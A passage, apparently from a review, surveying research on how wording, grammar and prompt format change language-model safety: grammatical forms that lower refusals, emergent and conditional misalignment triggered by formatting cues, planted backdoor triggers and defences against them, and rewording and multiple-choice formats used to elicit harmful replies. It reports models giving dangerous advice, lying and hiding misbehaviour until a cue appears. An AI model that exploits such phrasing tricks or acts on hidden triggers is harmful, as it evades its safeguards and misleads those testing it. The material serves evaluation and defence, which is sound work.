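Even the fall in refusals to 2.5% is hard to attribute to grammar. The synonym version has the same sequence of parts of speech as the exact version, but the model still refused 35.7% of requests when it was placed in front of them. That is only slightly below the baseline, given that chance alone can move a rate by about 3 points either way with 1,000 requests. The paraphrase, which has the same meaning but different grammar, gave a similar rate of 34.9%. Replacing the original words therefore removed nearly all of the effect, whether or not the grammar changed. The exact wording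 is itself an instruction, and it may have worked by giving the model a different task.

Shaib and colleagues used the bare request as their baseline and didn't test neutral text of the same length, so their study can't show how much of any change comes from adding any sentence at all. Pan and colleagues had a length control when they padded their chatbot prompt. The closest equivalent in Shaib and colleagues' study is the disfluent version, which is meaningless but keeps the template's grammar. It lowered refusals in one position and raised them in the other three, which is at least consistent with added text shifting this model's refusals unpredictably.

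The study also counts only refusals, so it gives no rate of harmful answers for the 1,000 requests. It includes several harmful replies, but a model that stops refusing may have started on the borrowed task instead of answering the request.

The researchers claim more in their summary than these numbers support. They write that the mathematics templates also reduce refusals, though less severely, but the bottom row of their results marks rises of 8.2 and 25.3 points with downward arrows. They also say in the abstract that the correlations can be used to bypass refusals in GPT-4o, but their main example is GPT-4o mini answering a question about how to "bomb" (do badly in) a job interview. The training data include this as a request to refuse, though few people would find it alarming.

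Press accounts went further. Zewe describes a general method in which a template that the model associates with "safe" data causes it to override its refusal policy. IT Brew's *Who needs tech? LLM hackers have a way with words* (2025) discusses the study alongside research on using poetry to get past safeguards, and repeats the Paris example. A reader of either would expect most borrowed patterns to lower refusals, but only 11 of the 20 conditions did, and the other 9 raised them.

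As with the JSON specifications, a keyword filter still receives the full harmful request. A trained classifier or guard model may have its own shortcuts, some of which affect toxicity scores.

### Commands and questions

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Mood Matters* that grammar affects refusal. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound similar, all phrased as commands, and had a model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms. Then they tested 16 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model refused less reliably when the same request was not a command. The attack success rate in the worst form was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands. These figures describe extremes, because they are for the worst of seven forms and an attack counted as successful if any of ten replies was harmful.

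The models could still recognise harm. A simple classifier using their internal states separated harmful requests from harmless ones with about 70% accuracy regardless of grammar, so the failure came somewhere between recognising the harm and refusing.

To find out where in the model this happens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, on Google's small Gemma 2 2B. One feature in an early layer responded to commands. When they amplified it, the model refused every harmful request not phrased as a command that it had previously answered. Amplifying random features by the same amount changed only 18% of those replies. Amplifying the command feature would make a poor safeguard, because the model also refused roughly half to two thirds of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones and that it had previously answered.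 Three larger models almost never refused everyday commands, so command grammar alone isn't enough to cause a refusal, but it seems to add to the harm signal.

This is a causal test, like Pan and colleagues' steering experiment and unlike the study of borrowed patterns. Training data are a plausible origin. Klerings and colleagues examined the chat-training data of three open model families and classified the last sentence of each prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 59% to 87% of these sentences, depending on the family and the stage of training. Nobody planted this imbalance, but someone who can alter training data could deliberately plant a grammatical trigger.

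A phrase's meaning can have a similar effect, which is easy to mistake for an effect of grammar. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, which shares two researchers with Shaib's study, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) split 2,134 harmful requests into a harmful topic and an ordinary phrase that specified the form of the answer. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often when the phrase was present. In the OLMo models, the phrases that had this effect were also more common in the training data. The effect correlated modestly with the phrase's length, which is another reason to control for length. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the effect comes mainly from what the phrase asks for, not from a token pattern that acts as a trigger. The exact wording in the refusal study could have worked the same way.

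### More varied training data

Shaib and colleagues recommend varied sentence structures within each subject area but didn't test this. For questions about opening hours, a developer might include "When does the library open on Sunday?", "Tell me the library's Sunday hours" and "I'd like to know whether the library opens on Sunday". It would be just as important to use the same structures for other subjects, so that no structure predicts the subject.

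Klerings and colleagues tried a narrower version of this repair. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on a sample of general instructions with either no safety examples, 1% safety examples phrased only as commands, or 1% safety examples in varied forms. The middle column shows results for commands, and the last shows results for the form that did worst after training on commands alone.

| Safety examples | Attack success, commands | Attack success, worst other form |
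|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% |
| Commands only | 0% | 85% |
| Varied forms | 23% | 8% |

With command-only examples, the model learned to refuse unsafe commands perfectly, but this barely carried over to the worst form. Varied examples fixed that form and hardly changed scores on general benchmarks, but they made the model less safe on plain commands. The researchers suggest two reasons. The varied set contained fewer safety examples phrased as commands, and the rest of the training data still consisted mostly of commands the model was supposed to follow. Adding varied examples without removing the original ones might avoid the loss, but they didn't try it.

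The finished Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 models still refused less reliably when a request wasn't a command, even though their safety examples already had a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of their data. Variety in the safety examples alone may not be enough if the other data is uniform. This supports the broader recommendation, which covers ordinary training data too. Klerings and colleagues treat their result as evidence of the cause, not as a full solution, since any dataset will contain some accidental pattern.

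Developers who fine-tune a model for one kind of writing can use a more limited fix, which is to add safety examples in the same style. Xiao and colleagues mixed 50 such examples into 10,000 ordinary training examples. In one of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning without safety examples raised the attack success rate for requests in that style by 39 points. With ordinary safety examples the rate rose by 17 points, and with style-matched ones it fell by about 2.

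### Reasoning models

Shaib and colleagues didn't test models that reason before answering, and Zewe lists testing them as future work. Reasoning might help, since a model that restates the question has another chance to detect that it is nonsense.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which Shaib also worked on, is the nearest follow-up. It had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step through questions with typing errors, missing small words or extra spaces. Reasoning made the model more accurate overall, but these changes still lowered its accuracy by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without reasoning. The changes also made the written reasoning worse, which may be why reasoning gave so little protection against them. The study changed words and spacing, so the result is only indirect evidence about sentence patterns.

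The same study included paraphrases, some of which changed the syntax. Averaged over six benchmarks, the most damaging kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and those of most of the open models by about 1 point or less. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points. Newer versions have since replaced both commercial models. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer by putting them into standard language, so the small losses could understate the effect of the varied sentences that people write. The losses also concern accuracy on exam questions. None of these tests measured whether reasoning makes refusals less dependent on grammar. In the forged-marker experiments, Qwen3-8B was easier to mislead with split markers when its reasoning was on.

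## Misbehaviour tied to the format of fine-tuning data

Accidental cues in ordinary training data mostly make a model somewhat less accurate or less likely to refuse requests. When the training examples are themselves harmful, a cue can trigger much worse behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave dangerous advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

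Their standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which is roughly how well the answer fits what a decent assistant would say. A coherent answer with an alignment score below 30 counts as misaligned.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on what the question looked like. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports that GPT-4o's rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding. The original experiments also included models fine-tuned on number sequences, which misbehaved only when a prompt shared features with the training data, so a tester who asked them plain questions would have found nothing wrong.

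Betley and colleagues compared the models trained on insecure code with two control groups. One group was trained on secure code written for the same prompts. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the prompts gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the standard test. The researchers concluded that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment when nothing in the prompt gives an innocent explanation for the code.

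### Misbehaviour behind a Python template

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues from training. They tested whether the usual fixes remove misbehaviour or only hide it. One fix is to dilute the bad data, so they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions and asked the resulting models the eight questions 100 times each. Half of the tests had no system message, and the other half had one telling the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding tasks.

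| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No system message, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Python template, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python template, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

When only one in ten fine-tuning examples was harmless, GPT-4o already looked safe on the standard test. Yet even when four in five were harmless, it misbehaved in the Python format almost as often as before. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies both in general and in particular contexts, and harmless conversations mainly correct the general ones.

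Another repair is to train on harmless conversations afterwards. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time (about 10 in 2,400) with the Python template and almost never without it. This repair came close to working, although the paper's summary groups it with the mixing result as a similar failure.

The control with the teaching prompts also looks less reassuring now. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same note, so the effect doesn't hold across models.

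The cue can be a topic instead of a format. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes in which only the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, were poisonous. Afterwards, 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none for someone bored on a road trip.

These experiments are all small and artificial. The most realistic case that Dubiński and colleagues cite comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. The misbehaviour disappeared from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the models as agents.

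### A formatting instruction as the cue

The models might have learned where to misbehave by contrast with the harmless data in these mixtures. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, removed the harmless data and fine-tuned three models only on bad medical advice. Every prompt included an instruction to put the reply between a start tag and an end tag.

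| Misaligned answers | Without the tag instruction | With the tag instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Training without harmless examples for contrast still tied the models' misbehaviour to a formatting instruction that appeared in all of their training data. Without that instruction, the models passed the standard test. The separation was weaker for bad financial advice, where the rate of misbehaviour without the instruction was between 6% and 16%.

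Saxena also reworded the instruction. Two rewordings lowered Qwen's rate from 21.8% to 11.2% and 10.0%, and Saxena concludes that the model responds to the instruction's meaning and not its surface form. But both rewordings still named the same two tags, so the model could have been responding to those strings. A second experiment used a phrase about a duck, and every variation contained the word "duck". One variation scored higher than the original, 23.8% against 17.5%, which Saxena takes as a sign of generalisation. Allowing for rounding, the duck results are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each is based on about 80 answers. If so, the difference between 19 answers and 14 could easily be chance.

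Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, kept the content of the training data and changed its format. In one dataset of odd tastes, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the assistant writes one that returns the same sentence. Changing the format reduced the misalignment rate in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

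They could also predict which prompts would bring out the behaviour. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts tended to draw worse answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering and 0 no relation, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training. The −0.73 is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the best-performing layer, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. In three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to misbehave.

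### Training with and without a chat template

Harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals too, and how much depends on the format. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match a larger model's output probabilities. They trained three students on the same harmless instructions, either in the usual chat template or as plain text. The table gives the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests.

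| Student and test format | Before distillation | Trained on plain text | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat template | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat template | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, chat template | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, plain text | 35.2% | 50.6% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, plain text | 19.9% | 41.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, plain text | 44.9% | 57.7% | 54.1% |

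Training on plain text looks almost risk-free in the first three rows, and Budathoki and colleagues suggest it for preserving safety in a model that will run with a chat template. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a similar result for Gemma, with 28.7% after plain text and 53.2% after chat-formatted data.

The last three rows, however, show that the students trained that way lost 13 to 21 points of safety when tested on plain text, and the chat test missed most of that loss. (On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern but Llama showed the reverse.) The advice is still useful for a hosted service that puts every message into the template, but less useful for someone who releases the weights, because other people can then run the model in any format.

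The researchers also compared each student's refusal direction with the one it had before training. The cosine similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 after plain-text training and 0.53 to 0.75 after training with the template. But they measured this with the chat template on, so the comparison would have missed the same damage that the chat test missed.

They attribute the loss mainly to the student's template, but their results suggest it came from using the template for both models. When Gemma's student prompts used the template but the larger model's prompts didn't, the attack success rate was 18.3%, no worse than with plain text for both. It reached 51.4% only when both used the template.

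### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a trigger that somebody puts into a model on purpose, usually by tampering with its training data or weights. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then does what the attacker chose. Nobody tried to create a trigger in the experiments on conditional misalignment, but the resulting models would look much like backdoored ones to a tester who doesn't know the cue.

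Fragility isn't a reliable way to tell the two apart. Saxena suggests it because changing a single character can disable a classical backdoor, but the planted phrase in the Gaperon models, described below, still works when its words are put in most other orders.

An attacker can also plant a grammatical trigger in training data. Suppose every film review in a training set that opens with an "although" clause is labelled "positive", whatever the critic thought. A classifier could learn to rely on the clause, just as models pick up unplanned correlations with grammar. Anyone who knew this could then get a scathing review classified as positive by opening it with such a clause. The review would be fluent and use ordinary words, so keyword filters and checks for odd characters would miss it. Fanchao Qi and colleagues proposed attacks of this kind in *Hidden Killer* (2021).

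Removing a backdoor is difficult when the defender doesn't know the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called Locphylax, which adds harmless backdoors with known triggers. In the model's last layer, the representations of the known and unknown triggers move close together, and the unknown trigger starts to produce the harmless output too. Further training then teaches the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, which also mostly disables the unknown one.

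| Average attack success rate | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| More fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Fine-Mixing, an earlier defence | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on the normal task improved or stayed within about one point of the untreated model's. However, the triggers tested were all fixed strings (a word, a phrase and a paragraph). A grammatical trigger has no fixed string, and its representation might not move towards the others in the same way, so these figures don't establish how well the defence would remove one.

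Fine-tuning on clean data barely helped two of the three models. This agrees with earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, in which planted behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial examples.

### A Latin phrase inside Gaperon

Gaperon is a family of French and English models. Its developers planted harmless backdoors in them during pretraining for researchers to study. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model that has been writing in English continue in French, and a second phrase switches it to German. Two teams with several members in common have traced how these backdoors work, and their conclusions about detection seem to conflict.

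Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied the French trigger in the model with 8 billion parameters. They ran the model once with the phrase intact and once with its tokens damaged, then copied the activations of one component from the intact run into the damaged one. If French came back, that component had been carrying the signal:

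recovery = (*patched* − *damaged*) / (*intact* − *damaged*)

Each term is the model's average score for common French tokens minus its average score for English ones. The typical value was about 5.5 with the phrase intact and −0.9 with it damaged. A component that raised the damaged run to 2.3 would therefore have a recovery of 3.2 / 6.4, or 50%.

They describe three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads (the units that mix in information from earlier tokens) combine the phrase's nine tokens at the position of the last one. The work is spread out, and no head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
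2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. Damaging that position at any layer removes nearly all of the effect.
3. In the last layer, a block that processes each position separately turns the signal into high scores for French tokens. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The first stage seems to detect each word and then add the results together, largely regardless of their order. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and about 96% of the time in four of the five other orders tested. In the fifth, a complete reversal, it worked only 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the tokens within and across words mostly stopped it from working.

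The researchers also trained small classifiers, or probes, to tell French from English using the activations at each layer. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer. They classified text with the trigger as English through most of the middle layers and as French only at the very end. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that a defence that checks the middle layers for French would miss the trigger.

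In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared real triggers with fake Latin phrases in three sizes of the Gaperon model and listed the ten attention heads that mattered most. They made a second list for ordinary text, where the model writes French because the preceding text is French. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German, whereas by chance they would seldom share any. The triggers therefore seem to reuse parts of the model that normally control its language, and Lasnier and colleagues suggest that monitoring those heads could reveal a trigger.

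The two findings may be compatible because they concern different layers. The most prominent shared French heads are in layers 27 and 30, while the probes failed most clearly in layers 17 to 26. The signal could pass through the middle of the network in a form that the probes don't detect, then enter the model's usual pathway for producing French near the end. Kulumba and colleagues also find that the last layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike.

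The two teams still disagree about how important the late heads are. Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the final block, which Lasnier and colleagues didn't test because they looked for individual components only among the heads. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, German was badly impaired, but French showed no significant effect in the two larger models. They suggest that French is close to a default for Gaperon, which was trained on a great deal of it. The case for monitoring heads is therefore weakest for the French trigger, the only one that both teams studied.

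The case for a hidden signal also has a gap. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's direction for French, but in layers 16 to 29 they couldn't find a stable French direction to compare it with. The failure of the probes is better supported. Neither team built a detector, and one that monitored language heads would also have to avoid flagging ordinary users who write in French.

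### Looking for a trigger nobody has listed

Suppose the town's developer downloads an open model for the library assistant and worries that it has a trigger. A keyword filter can't help, because the developer doesn't know which words to look for. Even guessing the trigger correctly might not be enough, since a filter that matched Gaperon's exact Latin phrase would miss four reorderings that work almost as well.

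Looking for text that resembles a known trigger is also unreliable. Some developers try to prevent emergent misalignment with inoculation prompting. During training, they use a system message that openly asks for the bad behaviour, to make the model less likely to learn it as a general habit. They then remove the message. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models and then tried many other system messages. The smaller model gave misaligned answers an average of 1.2% of the time with no message and 48.1% with the training message.

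To predict which other messages would bring the behaviour back, they measured how similar each one was to the training message, both in its text and in the model's internal states just before it replied. The rank correlation with misbehaviour in the smaller model was 0.67 for text and 0.89 for internal states. In a simpler test, where the unwanted habit was writing in capitals, it was −0.24 for text and 0.90 for internal states. In an extreme example found by Dubiński and colleagues, a message with the opposite meaning to the training message also brought the behaviour back. Internal states are more useful than wording here, but the developer needs access to them and has to know the training context. Developers who download a model can access its internal states, but they usually don't have the training data.

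A larger test set is not enough if all its questions have the same format. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual handful of questions with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. It leaves out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data in order to measure how far misbehaviour spreads. This suits the paper's purpose, but it also removes some of the prompts most likely to activate a conditional trigger.

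Whether a model shows a behaviour learned in fine-tuning can depend on the system message used in testing. In *subliminal learning*, one model picks up another's preference, such as a liking for wolves, from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the preference tended to weaken or vanish when the system message in the test differed from the one in training.

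Finished models can also link the format of a prompt to unwanted behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers used a Python tool that the finished model doesn't have. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths questions made Tülu 3 try to use the missing tool 50% more often, invent its results and get more answers wrong. Developers who have the training data can improve their safety tests by putting the questions into the layout of each dataset they used.

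A developer who doesn't have the fine-tuning data has to search for triggers. Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF that starts from a description of an unwanted behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request. It writes prompts with random combinations of features, scores the replies, and then uses the features from the worst cases more often. It found failures in all seven models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and most of the failures persisted after small changes of wording. SURF needs no list of triggers, but it can only combine features that it already has descriptions for, so it might well discover that LaTeX or a style of question causes trouble but would be very unlikely to come up with three particular Latin words.

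A filter can check a model's reply without identifying the trigger. If a Python template makes a model recommend something dangerous, a guard model can still flag the advice if it checks text inside code. A toxicity classifier would catch less, and both would miss an unexpected answer in French.

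## The same harmful requests in five wordings

Most safety tests make each harmful request once, in plain English, and report how often the model refused. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five wordings each and had one judge score all 9,250 replies. The most dangerous rewrite varied by model, and the average rate of unsafe replies stayed between about 8% and 13%. But every model gave unsafe replies to some requests that it had handled safely in the original wording.

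### Five fixed versions of each request

The requests came from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, and covered physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing. Some earlier studies asked the tested model to translate or rephrase a request before answering it, which mixes its skill at rewriting with its safety. Zhou and colleagues prepared every version beforehand and sent the same text to all five models. A harmless request shows what the versions look like:

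| Form | How they made it | Harmless example | Intent preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Copied from the benchmark | Explain how to renew a library card | |
| Paraphrase | Machine translation into a distant language, such as Finnish, and back | Describe how to extend a library card | 91.9% |
| Translation | Machine translation into Chinese | 请说明如何续办借书证 | 93.8% |
| Mixed language | A program that puts Chinese noun phrases into the English sentence | Explain how to renew 借书证 | 94.1% |
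| Indirect question | A rewrite by the model DeepSeek-V3 | How might someone go about renewing a library card? | 82.4% |

The last column gives the share of rewrites that, according to the judge, kept the intent of the original request. A rewrite that loses the harmful purpose makes the model look safer than it is, and this happened most often with the indirect questions. Excluding the rewrites that failed this check made little difference to the main result. However, the same judge rated both intent and safety, so a flaw in its judgement could affect both ratings.

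### How far to trust the judge

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer made none of the five tested models. It decided whether each reply refused the request and whether it gave useful harmful content. A human annotator then labelled 185 of the replies without seeing the judge's answers. Zhou and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

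A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On unsafe content, the judge and the annotator reached 0.86 overall, with 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed language. The researchers call the agreement stable across languages, but with only 55 to 75 replies in each group, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

GPT-4o, as a second judge, agreed with Claude on 95.2% of another 250 replies. Because unsafe replies are rare, the two judges would agree about 85.3% of the time by chance, so kappa was only (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.67. Claude marked 21 replies unsafe and GPT-4o marked 19. These figures imply that they agreed on only 14 of the 26 replies that at least one of them marked. The totals are therefore more reliable than the individual labels, which is a concern when one unsafe label out of five decides how a request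 counts.

The judge's instructions also affect the measured harmful rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave the same judge model 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek-V3's harmful rate on HarmBench ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across these versions. Most of the variation probably came from copyright requests, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Zhou and colleagues used the same judge instructions for every form, and their four categories don't include copyright, so the choice of instructions should affect their comparisons less than their absolute rates.

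### Stable averages, changing requests

Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply to one request in ten in the original wording, and to one in ten in a paraphrase. If it fails on the same request both times, 10% of the requests are unsafe in at least one form. If it fails on different requests, 20% are. The average is 10% in both cases. The any-form rate distinguishes them:

any-form rate = requests with at least one unsafe reply / all requests

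Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 55 of the 370 original requests (14.9%). Its rates for the four rewrites were lower, at 14.3%, 7.8%, 6.5% and 7.3%, so a tester who compared only averages would conclude that rewording made the model safer. But 48 requests that got a safe reply in their original wording got an unsafe one in at least one rewrite. In total, 103 requests (27.8%) got at least one unsafe reply, and these requests failed in an average of 1.8 of their five forms.

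| Model | Original | Worst single form | Any of the five | Safe in the original, unsafe in a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

The any-form rate was higher than the worst single-form rate for all five models, by 3.3 to 12.9 points. The size of the gap is more informative than its direction, because an any-form rate can never be the lower of the two. The rate also depends on how many forms a tester tries. On average, testing one form chosen at random found 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, and testing three found 85%. Those shares apply only to this set, and testing a different sixth form might still find many new failures.

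Zhou and colleagues also compared each rewrite with the original on each model. After correction for the number of tests, six of the 20 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the rewrite lowered the unsafe rate in five of them. In the sixth, which tested Chinese translations on GPT-4o-mini, the result changed from safe to unsafe for 24 requests and from unsafe to safe for 2. The tests could have missed smaller effects, because the result changed for only 26 requests in a typical comparison.

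The finding that no rewrite was always the worst may not hold for other kinds of rewording. When Klerings and colleagues varied the grammar of English requests, one grammatical form had the highest attack success rate on all 16 models they tested. This may be because those models share the bias towards commands that the researchers found in training data.

### Separating wording from chance

A model given five attempts at a request has more chances to fail than a model given one, even if the wording makes no difference. To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. As in the main test, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to 0. DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording 98% of the time, but neither model produced a new unsafe case in 370 requests. The rewrites produced new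 unsafe cases for 9.2% and 6.2% of requests, so chance is an unlikely explanation for these two models. The researchers didn't run this control on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap.

They also argue that five independent measurements would have given any-form rates of 26% to 58%, well above the observed 12% to 28%. This is weaker evidence against chance, because random variation would also make failures overlap by repeatedly affecting the requests closer to the boundary of what a model will answer.

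Other models may be less consistent. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Even at temperature 0, the judge's label changed between runs for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed for 13% to 24%. Some of these changes came from the judge, since at least 9 of the 81 prompts with changing labels for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 had five identical replies.

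Larsen's rates aren't directly comparable with the zero in Zhou and colleagues' control, because Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial help and full help), counted changes in any direction, and included copyright requests, which were by far the least stable. Larsen's results suggest that testers should measure the noise separately for each model.

### Harmless prompts that become refusals

Rewording can also make a model refuse something it should answer. Zhou and colleagues applied the same four rewrites to 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound risky. Each model answered the original but refused at least one rewrite for between 6% and 18% of the prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this was more common than a safe reply turning unsafe.

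Rewording therefore seems to make decisions less consistent in both directions, rather than only weakening safety. The comparison is rough because the harmful and harmless prompts covered different topics, and the repeated-run control used only harmful prompts.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for the same inconsistency in about 10,000 prompts that their filters had passed as harmless, grouped into sets of paraphrases. Mistral 7B refused 4.65% of the prompts and Qwen3-8B refused 4.66%. But by the researchers' measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent with its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure is hard to interpret because it depends on how differently a model processes a refused prompt and the nearest accepted ones, and prompts that really do differ more would also score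 higher. Counting how many sets contain both answers and refusals would be simpler.

### What the five forms leave out

Zhou and colleagues only translated or reworded the requests. They didn't change delimiters or add markup, so their results don't measure how a single separator can alter an exam score or how JSON tool specifications can weaken refusals. Three of the four rewrites depend on the same machine-translation tool and may share its quirks. The fourth, which uses indirect questions, doesn't depend on that tool and by itself added 1.1 to 4.6 points of new unsafe cases in the three models for which the researchers give figures.

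The tests cover only single messages in English and Chinese, sent to five fairly old models. Each reply stopped at 256 tokens, so some may have ended before they became harmful.

### Multiple-choice questions

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the task. They wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese, translated them into English and gave each one four harmful answer options. They put the questions to 14 models in seven formats, from an open question to increasingly strict demands for a choice. None of the formats offered refusal as an option.

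On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 1.0% in the open format to 31.0% in the fifth format, where rates generally peaked. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0% to 72.3%, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 6% in every format. The researchers didn't count replies that gave only an option's letter.

The harmful options explain much of this rise. When Chen and colleagues kept the harmful question but made the options harmless, the share of replies with concrete harmful detail fell from 27–71% to at most 2% in the four models they tested. Removing the options cut GPT-4o's attack success rate from 31.0% to 8.7%. The options add harmful text, so this isn't purely a change of surface form, and a keyword filter or guard model would have more to detect than in the open question.

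Adding a fifth option to refuse was a simple fix for most of the models the researchers tested. On the English questions, it lowered the attack success rate from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max. But the rate for Llama-3.1-8B only fell from 70.0% to 64.7%, so the researchers fine-tuned that model. Training it on refusals alone made it refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. When they trained it on 210 harmful and 210 harmless questions in the same format, its attack success rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to 0%, and it refused none of 60 new harmless ones. This was a small trial on one model and one format.

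Epifantsev and colleagues used a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B chose the correct option about as often for questions it usually refused in the open form as for those it never refused.

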